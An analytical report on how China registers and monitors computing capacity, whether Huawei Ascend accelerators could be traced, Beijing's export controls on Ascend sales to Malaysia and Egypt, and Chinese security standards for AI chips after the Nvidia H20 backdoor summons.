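### The separate register of larger sites

Officials also count computing facilities through a channel that isn't limited to public computing power. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, a January 2025 notice from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, passed on a request from MIIT. It told operators to enter each computing centre above 100 standard racks separately in the China Computing Power Platform's registration system and update its figures.

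A standard rack here means 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. That is enough to power about 170 chips, assuming roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. If the Shenzhen firm that secretly bought 300 chips from Lanzhou put them all in one building, they would draw about 450 kilowatts and the building should be on the register. The firm could avoid registering a site of its own by splitting the chips between two sites or renting space in a large data centre that is already registered. Still, the threshold is low enough to cover any site that could train a large model.

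The register exists because officials didn't know how much computing power the country had. In its 2025 report on the computing economy, CAICT admits that the government had struggled to keep its statistics up to date with growth, and describes the platform as a way to record all computing power in one ledger. The report puts the totals for March 2025 at 10.431 million standard racks and 748 exaFLOPS of AI computing at 16-bit precision.

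A national survey in April 2025, ordered jointly by the state planning commission, MIIT and the National Data Administration, went into more detail. Shanghai's instructions, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), required owners of finished, unfinished and planned facilities to report the number of chips in each and the share that were Chinese-made, along with investment, racks and electricity. The figures had to be as of midnight on 31 March, and companies submitted them on stamped paper and a USB stick.

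Of these systems, the survey comes closest to tracking individual accelerators, but it only counts them. If officials repeated it, the share of Chinese-made chips would also help them see whether state-funded centres had obeyed the later order to buy domestic chips. Shanghai held companies responsible for errors and forbade anyone to leak or sell the data, so it evidently considers even the counts sensitive.

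In January 2026, MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources to be in place in all 31 mainland provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year, as 王 and 孙 (2026) reported for state television in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*. The readings go through the China Computing Power Platform, which also holds the register, and MIIT wants the quality of the data checked. This monitoring could matter more for tracing than the compute identifiers, because it can include companies that offer nothing to the public. MIIT has not said publicly whether the readings will include chips.

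Local governments are adding their own systems. Shanghai's data bureau runs a platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power alongside the interconnection platform. *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), the city's call for partners, lists a different telephone number for each. Suppliers apply to join, promise to report the type and scale of their resources, and may get financial support in return. Officials could find errors by comparing data from the two platforms, but suppliers could also end up reporting the same chips twice, in different formats, without anyone comparing the reports.

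MIIT's computing target for 2030 gives it another reason to want reliable totals. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing by 2030. Hart's figures may be unreliable, since the same article puts Huawei's 2025 production at 300,000 Ascend chips, less than half of IDC's count.

If the target uses the same precision as CAICT's total, it is 13 times the capacity of March 2025. Capacity would have to grow about 56 percent a year to reach it, somewhat faster than the 49 percent CAICT reports for the previous five years. An H100 supplies about one petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so Huawei's entire 2026 output, on Epoch AI's estimate, would add a little under 900 exaFLOPS, about a tenth of what China would need.

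Officials can meet a target for installed capacity with chips that nobody uses. They need an honest count from each site to meet the target, and they need to know how busy each pool is to put idle chips to use, but neither task requires them to identify individual Ascend chips.

### Whether any of the checks reach the chip

Government-affiliated researchers have proposed stronger checks for the identifiers. *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, by 刘, 张 and colleagues (2026), most of them at CAICT, describes a system with "dynamic validation" and "identity authentication". The abstract is about identifying computing resources and doesn't mention chips, factory-installed keys or secure hardware, although the quoted terms would fit a chip that proves its identity with a secret key.

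Under the construction scheme, a node certifies a supplier when the supplier registers, so authentication most likely proves only that a reading comes from a registered supplier or its gateway. Dynamic validation most likely compares the pool's description on file with its current state. Both checks would help against an impostor or an outdated entry, but a registered supplier that had sold some of its chips and altered its software to hide the loss could probably pass them.

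A stricter version of validation would send the pool a standard job and time it. If a centre claims 100 petaFLOPS but takes twice as long as it should, something is wrong. The timing might also indicate the model of chip, because different designs are good at different calculations. But it couldn't show which individual chips did the work, and a supplier with spare capacity elsewhere could secretly run the job there.

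刘 and colleagues also describe "real-time positioning", which almost certainly means finding a resource on the network rather than verifying its physical location. A companion paper, *基于算力标识符的类DNS解析机制研究* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026), explains how a computer would look up an identifier in three stages. The method copies the internet's domain name system, which turns the name of a website into a network address. CAICT likewise compares the identifier to a web address, which doesn't prove which building the server is in.

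The network comes closest to tracking individual accelerators through billing. CAICT expects suppliers to sell AI computing by the card-hour, which requires them to count the cards in use. Their scheduling software also has to distinguish between cards to assign them work. Most centres therefore already hold a list of their accelerators in their own systems, and MIIT could ask for it without any change to the chips. Because the list would consist of software labels or serial numbers, which an operator can edit, it would improve the facility register but fall well short of reliably identifying each device.

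### A substitute more than a first step

The network could plausibly lead towards chip-level tracing. Regulators will have a national system of codes, a live connection to each pool and staff whose job is to supervise both. They have already asked companies how many chips they hold. If the automated readings disagree with the totals companies declared, asking for a list of devices would be an obvious and easy next step.

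The stronger evidence suggests that the government isn't planning for device identity, which would require involving chipmakers early because they install the keys. The scheme lists five kinds of participant: organisations that run nodes, suppliers of computing power, companies that resell or schedule it, application providers and providers of dedicated network lines. Chipmakers aren't among them. Huawei would take part through its cloud business, like any other supplier, but the scheme gives it no role as the maker of the Ascend.

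Sellers of computing power are also moving toward charging for output rather than hardware. The operators of the new electricity node plan to measure and charge for their services in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Lü wants Guoxin No. 1 to produce tokens too, so that it can sell products as well as rent out computing power. A customer who pays by the token has no reason to care which chip produced it, so a platform built for that customer will tend to hide which chips it uses.

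Collecting more detail would also create a security risk, because a national list of every accelerator, with its owner and rack, would be a valuable target for theft. 王睿宁, 孔 and colleagues (2026) warn in *算力互联网安全风险与治理路径研究* that a network with central control and scattered, varied hardware creates complex security risks.

The network is therefore mostly a substitute for tracing chips when the goal is to put idle capacity inside China to work. It shows officials the load on each pool, and identifying the chips in the pool would add little. It does much less about resale or smuggling, because the people involved can avoid joining the network.

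The national operating rules could still change this. If they require suppliers to list their accelerators by serial number, the network will have a weak way to identify individual chips, and inspectors will be able to check the list against the hardware in the racks. MIIT will have begun to establish device identity if the rules also require each accelerator to sign its own readings.

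## Beijing's control over Ascend exports

China's national computing network operates only inside the country, so officials can't use it to track Ascend chips that Huawei sells abroad. Beijing might still want to track those chips, as Washington wants to track Nvidia's, but only if it cares where they end up. So far it seems more interested in helping Huawei sell abroad than in restricting exports.

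### What Chinese law can restrict

Chinese export law treats goods, such as finished servers, separately from technology, such as a chip's layout or a method for linking chips into a cluster.

The main statute for goods is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers military and nuclear items, dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and other items that affect national security. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence and must submit documents showing who will use the item and for what. The user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without Beijing's permission. Officials can also impose temporary controls on items that aren't on a control list.

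The State Council's dual-use regulations, in force since December 2024, let the Ministry of Commerce put a foreign buyer on a watch list for failing to cooperate with checks on how it uses an item. The ministry can also extend the rules to transfers between foreign countries, including transfers of goods made abroad with specified Chinese parts or technology.

These powers are broad enough to cover an Ascend, but it is unclear whether Huawei needs a licence to export one. In 2015 the ministry began requiring licences for certain high-performance computers. But regulators usually rate such computers by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use, and AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic. Even a large Ascend server might therefore fall below a threshold based on high-precision speed.

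China controls exports of know-how through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision that would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

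AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the rules as proposals on 2 November, although the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) suggests that they are already in force.

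If the ministries adopt the draft, Huawei may need permission to license an accelerator design to a foreign company, or may be barred from doing so. However, "chip design" is a broad heading, and the final wording could be narrower. Selling a finished server doesn't transfer the design, so this part of the draft probably wouldn't stop Ascend shipments.

The item on computing clusters could matter more, because Huawei competes by linking many weaker chips together. The Straits Times reports that Huawei's SuperPod design will soon connect as many as 100,000 Ascends. A contract to build such a system abroad would probably require Huawei's engineers to explain some networking know-how to the people running it. The ministries could therefore control the sale of a large cluster without controlling the sale of individual servers.

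The lack of a clear licence requirement may not limit Beijing much. Huawei is the only seller of Ascends, and it depends on the state for factory capacity and many of its customers. Officials who wanted to stop a foreign sale could tell the company not to make it.

### Malaysia and Egypt

Huawei had no confirmed foreign sales of Ascend chips as of late August 2026, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). In 2025 the company tried to sell roughly 2,000 chips in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. It offered its second-best model because it was making too few of the 910C.

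The Egyptian bid is the best documented, since Bloomberg's reporters saw documents and spoke to unnamed people. Huawei offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips and said it could build the centres in 12 months. A cloud for training AI models would use 1,408 top-end Ascend 950 series chips. Two clusters for running finished models would use the other 600, which would be either the same chips or the older 910B. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the centres are meant for military, surveillance and other government uses.

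The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on 1 September. Xi and his Egyptian counterpart promised closer cooperation on AI but signed no agreement on it. On 9 September, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion, 200-megawatt site that will use Nvidia technology. The first phase will be 20 megawatts and cost $200 million over three years, according to *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (Estado de Minas, 2026), an AFP report. By late September, Egypt was also preparing a cooperation memorandum with Nvidia, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*.

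*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats this as an American win. That is fair for the big project, but AFP doesn't say that Egypt rejected Huawei's bid, and the two projects may be separate. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Huawei's 2,008 Ascends would draw about 3 megawatts, a fraction of even the first phase of the Nvidia site. Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies are behind that site, while Huawei was answering a government tender, so Egypt could still buy from both.

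Malaysia could become a bigger customer. Its government is seriously considering basing a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under domestic control on Huawei chips, according to the Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The chip under consideration is the 910C, which Washington has specifically warned other countries against using. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) reports that nobody has signed anything and that the number of chips is unclear.

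Malaysia had announced no supplier as of 8 September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). One person familiar with the government's discussions said it regarded the choice as purely commercial, as relayed in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). The government may find that position hard to maintain. In November, Malaysian data centres were advised not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026). The advice concerns data centres' customers rather than their chip suppliers, but it suggests that American pressure influences decisions in Malaysia.

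The head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America told the South China Morning Post that the company was also studying whether to sell the new chips there.

### Market share abroad, shortage at home

The Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. It also reports that Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers and has raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies. Huawei could therefore have sold the chips it sends to Cairo to Chinese labs instead.

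This conflict hardly matters at the scale of the Egyptian bid. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, so 1,408 of them is less than two days' production. The whole bid comes to just over 1 percent of the chips that DeepSeek plans to install at its site in Inner Mongolia. By supplying the chips, Huawei would gain its first foreign government customer and could show other buyers that it can deliver.

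Supplying Malaysia would take more chips. If each 910C costs $25,000 and the government spent its entire budget on them, it would get about 20,000, or nearly 5 percent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for 2026. The real order would be smaller, because the budget also has to cover buildings, networking and staff. The 910C has already sold out in China, so buyers there would notice the loss of several thousand chips, but China's overall supply of computing power wouldn't change much.

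Winning a serious share of the world market would significantly reduce China's own chip supply. If Huawei exported a fifth of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, China would lose 300,000 of them, nearly twice DeepSeek's planned cluster. Beijing would then have to decide whether it cares more about foreign market share or domestic supply. It has not had to choose yet, because Huawei's production problems and American pressure have kept the company's exports near zero.

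Some indirect evidence suggests that officials would lean towards allowing exports. They have refused to let most of Nvidia's H200s in from Hong Kong, which suggests that they would give up some computing power to help the domestic industry. Foreign customers would help that industry too, because their programmers would learn Huawei's software and their data centres would come to rely on its spare parts and updates. But the H200s are American, and officials may be less willing to give up Ascends that DeepSeek is waiting for.

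The plan to export Ascend chips may be Huawei's rather than Beijing's. Huawei wants to compete with Nvidia, so it has its own reasons to bid in Egypt, and Xi's visit a week after the bid became public doesn't show that he promoted it. Huawei has pursued foreign governments for more than a year, and the state does not appear to have stopped it.

If the shortage did lead officials to limit exports, they would need to count the chips leaving China, which they could do with Huawei's sales records and customs declarations. They would not need to trace the chips afterwards, because moving an exported Ascend from one foreign country to another doesn't change the supply in China. They would need another reason to trace chips abroad, such as keeping them from a particular army or a foreign chip laboratory.

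### What the rare-earth rules asked of foreign companies

China has already claimed the right to control goods after they leave the country, in its rules on rare earths. These are 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of them, including two used in magnets for electric cars and missiles.

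In October 2025, the Ministry of Commerce added five more metals to its export controls and, for the first time, extended the rare-earth controls to products that foreign companies make abroad. Under Announcement No. 61, a foreign company would need Beijing's licence to ship certain magnets and related goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value.

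The applicant would have to tell the ministry who would use the goods and for what. The ministry planned to examine some uses case by case, including making advanced chips and AI research with military potential. Sellers would also have to pass a compliance notice to the next company in the chain. A German magnet maker would therefore have to trace the origin of a few cents' worth of metal, ask its customers how they would use the product, and report the answers to the ministry in Beijing.

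No foreign company has yet had to do this. The rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them in November as part of a trade truce with Washington. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension would have ended, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) links the extension to an expected meeting between Xi and President Trump. The April 2025 licences remain in force.

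Beijing has used a similar approach for other materials. A 2024 notice generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and required stricter checks on the users and uses of graphite. China has suspended that clause until 27 January 2027 but still bans dual-use exports to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The notice also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed the listed Chinese goods on to American buyers.

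Inside China, the State Council's rare-earth regulations, in force since October 2024, require companies to record where their products go and enter this in a national traceability system. The government thus traces domestic sales of a material it considers strategic and has asserted the right to trace them abroad, so it does not object to cross-border tracing in itself when it is the one in control.

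The rare-earth rules are weaker evidence about chips than they may seem, because they required only paperwork, roughly at the level of a sales record. A metal powder can't hold a cryptographic key, so Beijing never had to decide whether it wanted one. The rules show that Beijing accepts end-use declarations and control over re-exports, but not whether it would build tracing into hardware.

Beijing also has much less leverage over chip buyers than over rare-earth buyers. A magnet maker that objects to China's paperwork has few other places to buy dysprosium, but Egypt had an American consortium forming as an alternative within days of the news of Huawei's bid. Malaysia is interested in Huawei partly because it wants control over its own data, which a supplier that insisted on checking every chip's location would undermine. Huawei would probably lose sales if it made heavy tracing demands while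 still trying to win its first customers.

### When an exported Ascend goes astray

A chip is diverted when it, or access to it, reaches a user or place that the controlling state did not approve. Before Ascend chips could be diverted in this sense, Beijing would have to set conditions on their export, either in a licence or by telling Huawei what to write into its contracts. For example, it could allow Huawei to sell to Telekom Malaysia on condition that the chips stay in Malaysia and serve Malaysian users.

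A subcontractor in Malaysia could sell an Ascend server to a broker, who ships it to another country. Something similar has happened with American chips. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that had been declared as electrical components and were meant for re-export to another Asian country, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

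Malaysia's customs officers would be less likely to help Beijing. The permit Malaysia introduced in 2025, under American pressure, applies to AI chips of US origin. Even for those chips, the authorities lack proper customer records, and the trade minister has asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Beijing could easily supply its own list, though, because Huawei would have only one or two customers in the country.

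As in the Lanzhou example, the sales record wouldn't show that the server had left, but a facility register with serial numbers would reveal the loss at the next inspection. Chinese officials would need Malaysia's permission to inspect a government data centre, but Huawei's engineers could check the serial numbers if they visited to maintain the equipment. A resource-pool identifier would help only if Telekom Malaysia agreed to report its capacity, since China's register doesn't cover Malaysia.

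A device identity check would detect the server if its new owner connected it to Huawei for an update. Whether location verification would detect it depends on where it went. Cairo is about 8,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 53 milliseconds, a clear change from the 2 or 3 milliseconds the server's earlier replies took. Singapore is only about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server there could reply in little more than 2 milliseconds and would pass a test loose enough to allow for ordinary network delays.

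Checking serial numbers during maintenance would probably work as well as any more sophisticated method for a few thousand chips at a handful of sites. Device identity would be more useful if Huawei sold to hundreds of foreign companies through resellers.

Telekom Malaysia could let an unapproved foreign company use the cluster over the internet. Because the servers wouldn't move, everything from the sales record to a location check would look normal, as with the secret rental in Lanzhou. The pool's management software could show more activity than the approved users would account for, but Beijing would need the operator's account records to identify the customer, and even those might list only a shell company.

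Beijing probably would not consider this diversion at all. The October draft covers the deployment abroad of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through programming interfaces. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said access through websites and mobile apps would also be exempt, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

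These exemptions are for people using Chinese models, and officials might treat the rental of raw computing power differently. If they applied the same logic, however, a foreigner who rented Ascends would be buying a service, and no export would take place. The United States has moved the other way, with its November 2026 rule on data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing has less to fear from remote users than Washington does, because renting gives foreign programmers a cheap way to try Huawei's chips, which Huawei wants them to do.

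No level of tracing would reliably catch someone who removes one Ascend chip from a server and sends it to a laboratory, where engineers open the package and photograph the circuits layer by layer. Once the chip loses power, it can't respond to an identity or location check, so it looks the same as a broken one. If 3 percent of Egypt's 2,008 chips failed in a year, about 60 would stop responding for ordinary reasons, and nobody would have reason to ask about one more.

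A rule that customers must return every failed chip to Huawei would work better. It would require only a register of serial numbers and someone to check the returned chips against it. A careful thief could send back a counterfeit with the right label. A device identity might expose the counterfeit, but only if the returned chip still worked well enough to sign a message.

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found an illicit TSMC die. The discovery drew attention to a supply route that Huawei would have preferred to keep quiet. The chip counts as diverted only if someone had forbidden its owner to pass it on. Export controls might not have prevented the teardown either, because a laboratory needs only one chip and can try to buy it inside China.

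The widely reported smuggling cases in Malaysia and elsewhere involve American chips. Huawei had no confirmed foreign sale before its Egyptian bid, so there have been few Ascends abroad to smuggle. A lack of Ascend smuggling so far would therefore be a poor guide to what might happen if Malaysia installed several thousand of them.

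## Security review and the objection to foreign tracking

Chinese officials have said little in public about whether Huawei's Ascend chips should be able to report their location. Their clearest statement about such features was a hostile one about an American chip. The same objection would apply to Huawei's chips if officials oppose remote tracking of any chip, but not if they oppose only tracking by Americans.

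### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia's representatives over what it called vulnerability and backdoor risks in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H200, to sell in China under US export rules. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to MLex's *China's Internet regulator summons Nvidia amid security concerns over H20 chips* (2025). The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection.

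The regulator gave three grounds, which appear in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that Nvidia's chips had recently been found to have serious security problems, that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for chip tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. The regulator didn't name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

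Senator Tom Cotton did introduce a bill in May 2025 that would make the Commerce Department require location verification in export-controlled AI chips, according to Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). But Nvidia had designed the H20 long before that, so the bill isn't evidence of what the chip contained. The claim that the technology is mature is plausible in general, since CNAS had noted that some chip firms can already switch off certain features remotely, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had built such a switch into the H20.

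Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, telling reporters that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Within days it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. *No Backdoors* compares a kill switch, a built-in way to disable a chip remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. But it defends software for performance monitoring and bug reporting, as long as the customer knows about it and consents.

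Both denials cover remote shutdown more clearly than location. A timing check like the one CNAS describes doesn't give the verifier access to the chip or control over it, so a chip could support such a check without contradicting Nvidia's first statement. The longer denial doesn't discuss location verification, unless "spyware" includes it. Nvidia was writing both to keep its Chinese customers and to dissuade American lawmakers from requiring kill switches.

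The dispute widened in mid-August, when Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Xinhua responded with a commentary accusing Washington of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game. The trackers were separate devices hidden among the goods and unrelated to the H20's design, but they made Chinese suspicion of American tracking look more reasonable than it had two weeks earlier.

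### What happened to the purchases

Nvidia had expected to sell a lot of H20s. Washington banned the sales in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, and Nvidia then ordered 300,000 of the chips from TSMC, according to a Reuters report that Deutsche Welle cites.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged its use for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

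H200 sales to China also started slowly. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary confirmed that China hadn't bought any (ChinaAET, 2026). Nvidia shipped the first ones in August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them.

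That sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources place in Hong Kong. A year before the recent price rise, Chinese buyers paid about 2 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 chips. Nvidia charges less for a bare chip than dealers charge per chip in a server, so $2.4 billion could have bought more, but 600,000 chips would mean a price of $4,000 each. Either the stockpile is much smaller than reported or most of it came through sales that Nvidia doesn't count as licensed sales to China.

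Nobody has publicly explained why the shipments stopped. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say in November why they stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast now includes no sales of these chips to China, but neither did its August forecast, just before it sold $2.4 billion worth. The halt raises doubts about a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

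Some state-linked buyers never seem to have been deterred. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans and contracts, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) involving restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes both plans and finished installations, so some of these chips may never arrive.

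### Three readings of the objection

If Beijing opposes all tracking in chips, Chinese rules would likely discourage makers from giving chips an identity that someone can check remotely. They would also likely treat a Huawei tracking feature as harshly as an American one.

China may oppose foreign control of tracking rather than tracking itself. Chinese rules could then require identifiable chips, as long as Chinese institutions approve the cryptography and Chinese firms hold the keys. The rules would probably be strictest about foreign products in government offices and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks.

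A more cynical possibility is that officials used the complaint as leverage in trade talks or as a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers. If so, we could infer nothing from it about tracking in Chinese chips, because officials would have chosen it for its effect on Nvidia. Evidence for this explanation would have to show that they pressed or eased the complaint as the negotiations changed.

### What Chinese rules ask of accelerators

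Chinese law requires certain network equipment to pass security certification or testing before anyone can sell it. The main compulsory list, which four government bodies updated in the *网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品目录* (2023), does not include accelerators. The network equipment on it consists of powerful routers, switches, rack servers and industrial controllers. A server qualifies only if it has at least eight ordinary processors with at least 14 cores each, so a two-processor server isn't covered no matter how many accelerators it contains.

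The state evaluates AI accelerators under a voluntary programme. On 26 May 2026, two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets, published their first list of "secure and reliable" AI chips. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, counts nine chips from seven makers, including the Ascend 310 and 910 and two from T-Head, and calls the certification a passport into critical sectors. Certification lasts three years. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* reports that all nine chips received Level I and that no AI chip has yet received a higher level.

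Cambricon and Kunlunxin are not on the list, but they didn't necessarily fail. Makers choose whether to submit their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*.

The evaluators assess core technology, security safeguards and whether the maker can sustain the product, from design to maintenance. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) reports that they judge the developer as well as the product. The criteria come from a 2024 guide for processors, operating systems and databases, which Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)* summarises. "Security safeguards" could include a device identity or start-up checks, but neither summary mentions them. Most of the criteria seem to concern whether China could keep making and supporting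 the chip if it lost its foreign suppliers.

The most detailed requirements are in the Cybersecurity Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration, which summoned Nvidia, supervises the association. The standard was published four months after the summons and took effect on 28 May 2026. Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head and other chipmakers helped write it, along with cloud companies, telecoms operators and a power grid company.

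An association standard doesn't bind anyone by itself, although buyers can require it in a contract. It also separates what a chip must have to comply from what the drafters recommend.

| Feature | Status in the standard | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Required | Read the maker's documents, or query the chip with a command |
| Identity certificate backed by secure hardware | Recommended | Request the certificate and confirm that it is valid |
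| Start-up check on the chip's software | Recommended | Tamper with the software and see whether the chip still starts |
| A way to close debugging ports | Required | Test whether closing them works |
| No interface that bypasses the chip's protections to reach its memory | Required | Scan for interfaces and try to extract data |
| Updates only from a genuine source | Required | Try to install altered software |
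| Location verification | No clause | None |
| Limits on remote access or shutdown by the maker | No clause | None |

The compulsory identifier is weaker than a device identity because the standard doesn't require the chip to use a secret key to prove that the number is its own. The identifier is harder to change than a label on the casing, but it could do little more than improve a facility register.

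The recommended certificate would rest on a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip that stores keys. The drafters want the certificate to help networks decide which devices to admit. But the evaluation procedure doesn't explicitly require evaluators to have the chip sign a fresh random number, and without that step a copied certificate could pass.

The standard also recommends, but does not require, protection against attackers who try to work out a key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. Evaluators who test for this take at least 100,000 measurements. A chip could comply with the standard without being tested and still have a key that a well-equipped attacker could extract, which would make it a poor basis for location verification.

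In a related technique called attestation, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has started and signs it with its secret key. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one to confirm that a genuine chip is running unaltered software. The standard recommends most of the features needed for this, including a start-up check after which an altered chip stops or raises an alarm. But it doesn't require or recommend that the chip send a signed report to anyone, so a chip could follow every recommendation without supporting attestation.

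This standard also applies China's cryptography rules to accelerators. Any cryptographic functions in the chip must meet at least the lowest security level of a Chinese standard for security chips, and the maker has to show a certificate from the national cryptography authority's testing centre. This gives a Chinese institution a say over the chip's cryptography but not the keys, and the standard doesn't specify who should hold them.

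A national standard, GB/T 45958-2025, covers the security of AI computing platforms, the hardware and software systems that run AI. It took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*. Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) describes an earlier draft as guidance on designing platforms and using their security modules and interfaces. The "T" in the code marks the standard as recommended, so it doesn't require Huawei to add anything. The association's chip standard lists the national standard only as background reading, so a chip can comply with the association's standard without following the national one.

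Start-up checks also appear in China's classified protection scheme, which ranks organisations' computer systems by the harm that a breach would cause. The Standardization Administration of China's *Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019) sets out how evaluators test those systems. Under the scheme's basic requirements, the organisation running a system "may" use a root of trust to check a device's start-up software and raise an alarm if someone has altered it. The check is therefore optional, and the provision applies to that organisation, not to the chipmaker. It also covers computing devices in general, so an evaluator could accept a check on the server without examining the accelerators inside it.

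Chinese rules cover accelerators, but mostly through voluntary standards and evaluations. None clearly requires a cryptographic device identity or attestation. The rules limit access by intruders more than access by the chip's maker.

### How the readings hold up

These documents suggest that Beijing does not oppose tracking as such. A regulator that wanted chips to be unidentifiable would probably not have let an association it supervises require a unique identifier and recommend an accompanying certificate so soon after the Nvidia affair. Officials also collect live readings from computing centres. They may still dislike location checks and remote shutdown in any chip, including Chinese ones. The rules are consistent with this, since none of them calls for either feature.

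Suspicion of foreign control explains more, including the Chinese certificate for cryptography, an evaluation programme that favours domestic technology, and H20 notices that were strictest about government work. The suspicion is also old. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, found that China's 2020 cybersecurity review rules reflected a worry that foreign products could give others leverage in Chinese networks. It compared this to American scrutiny of Huawei.

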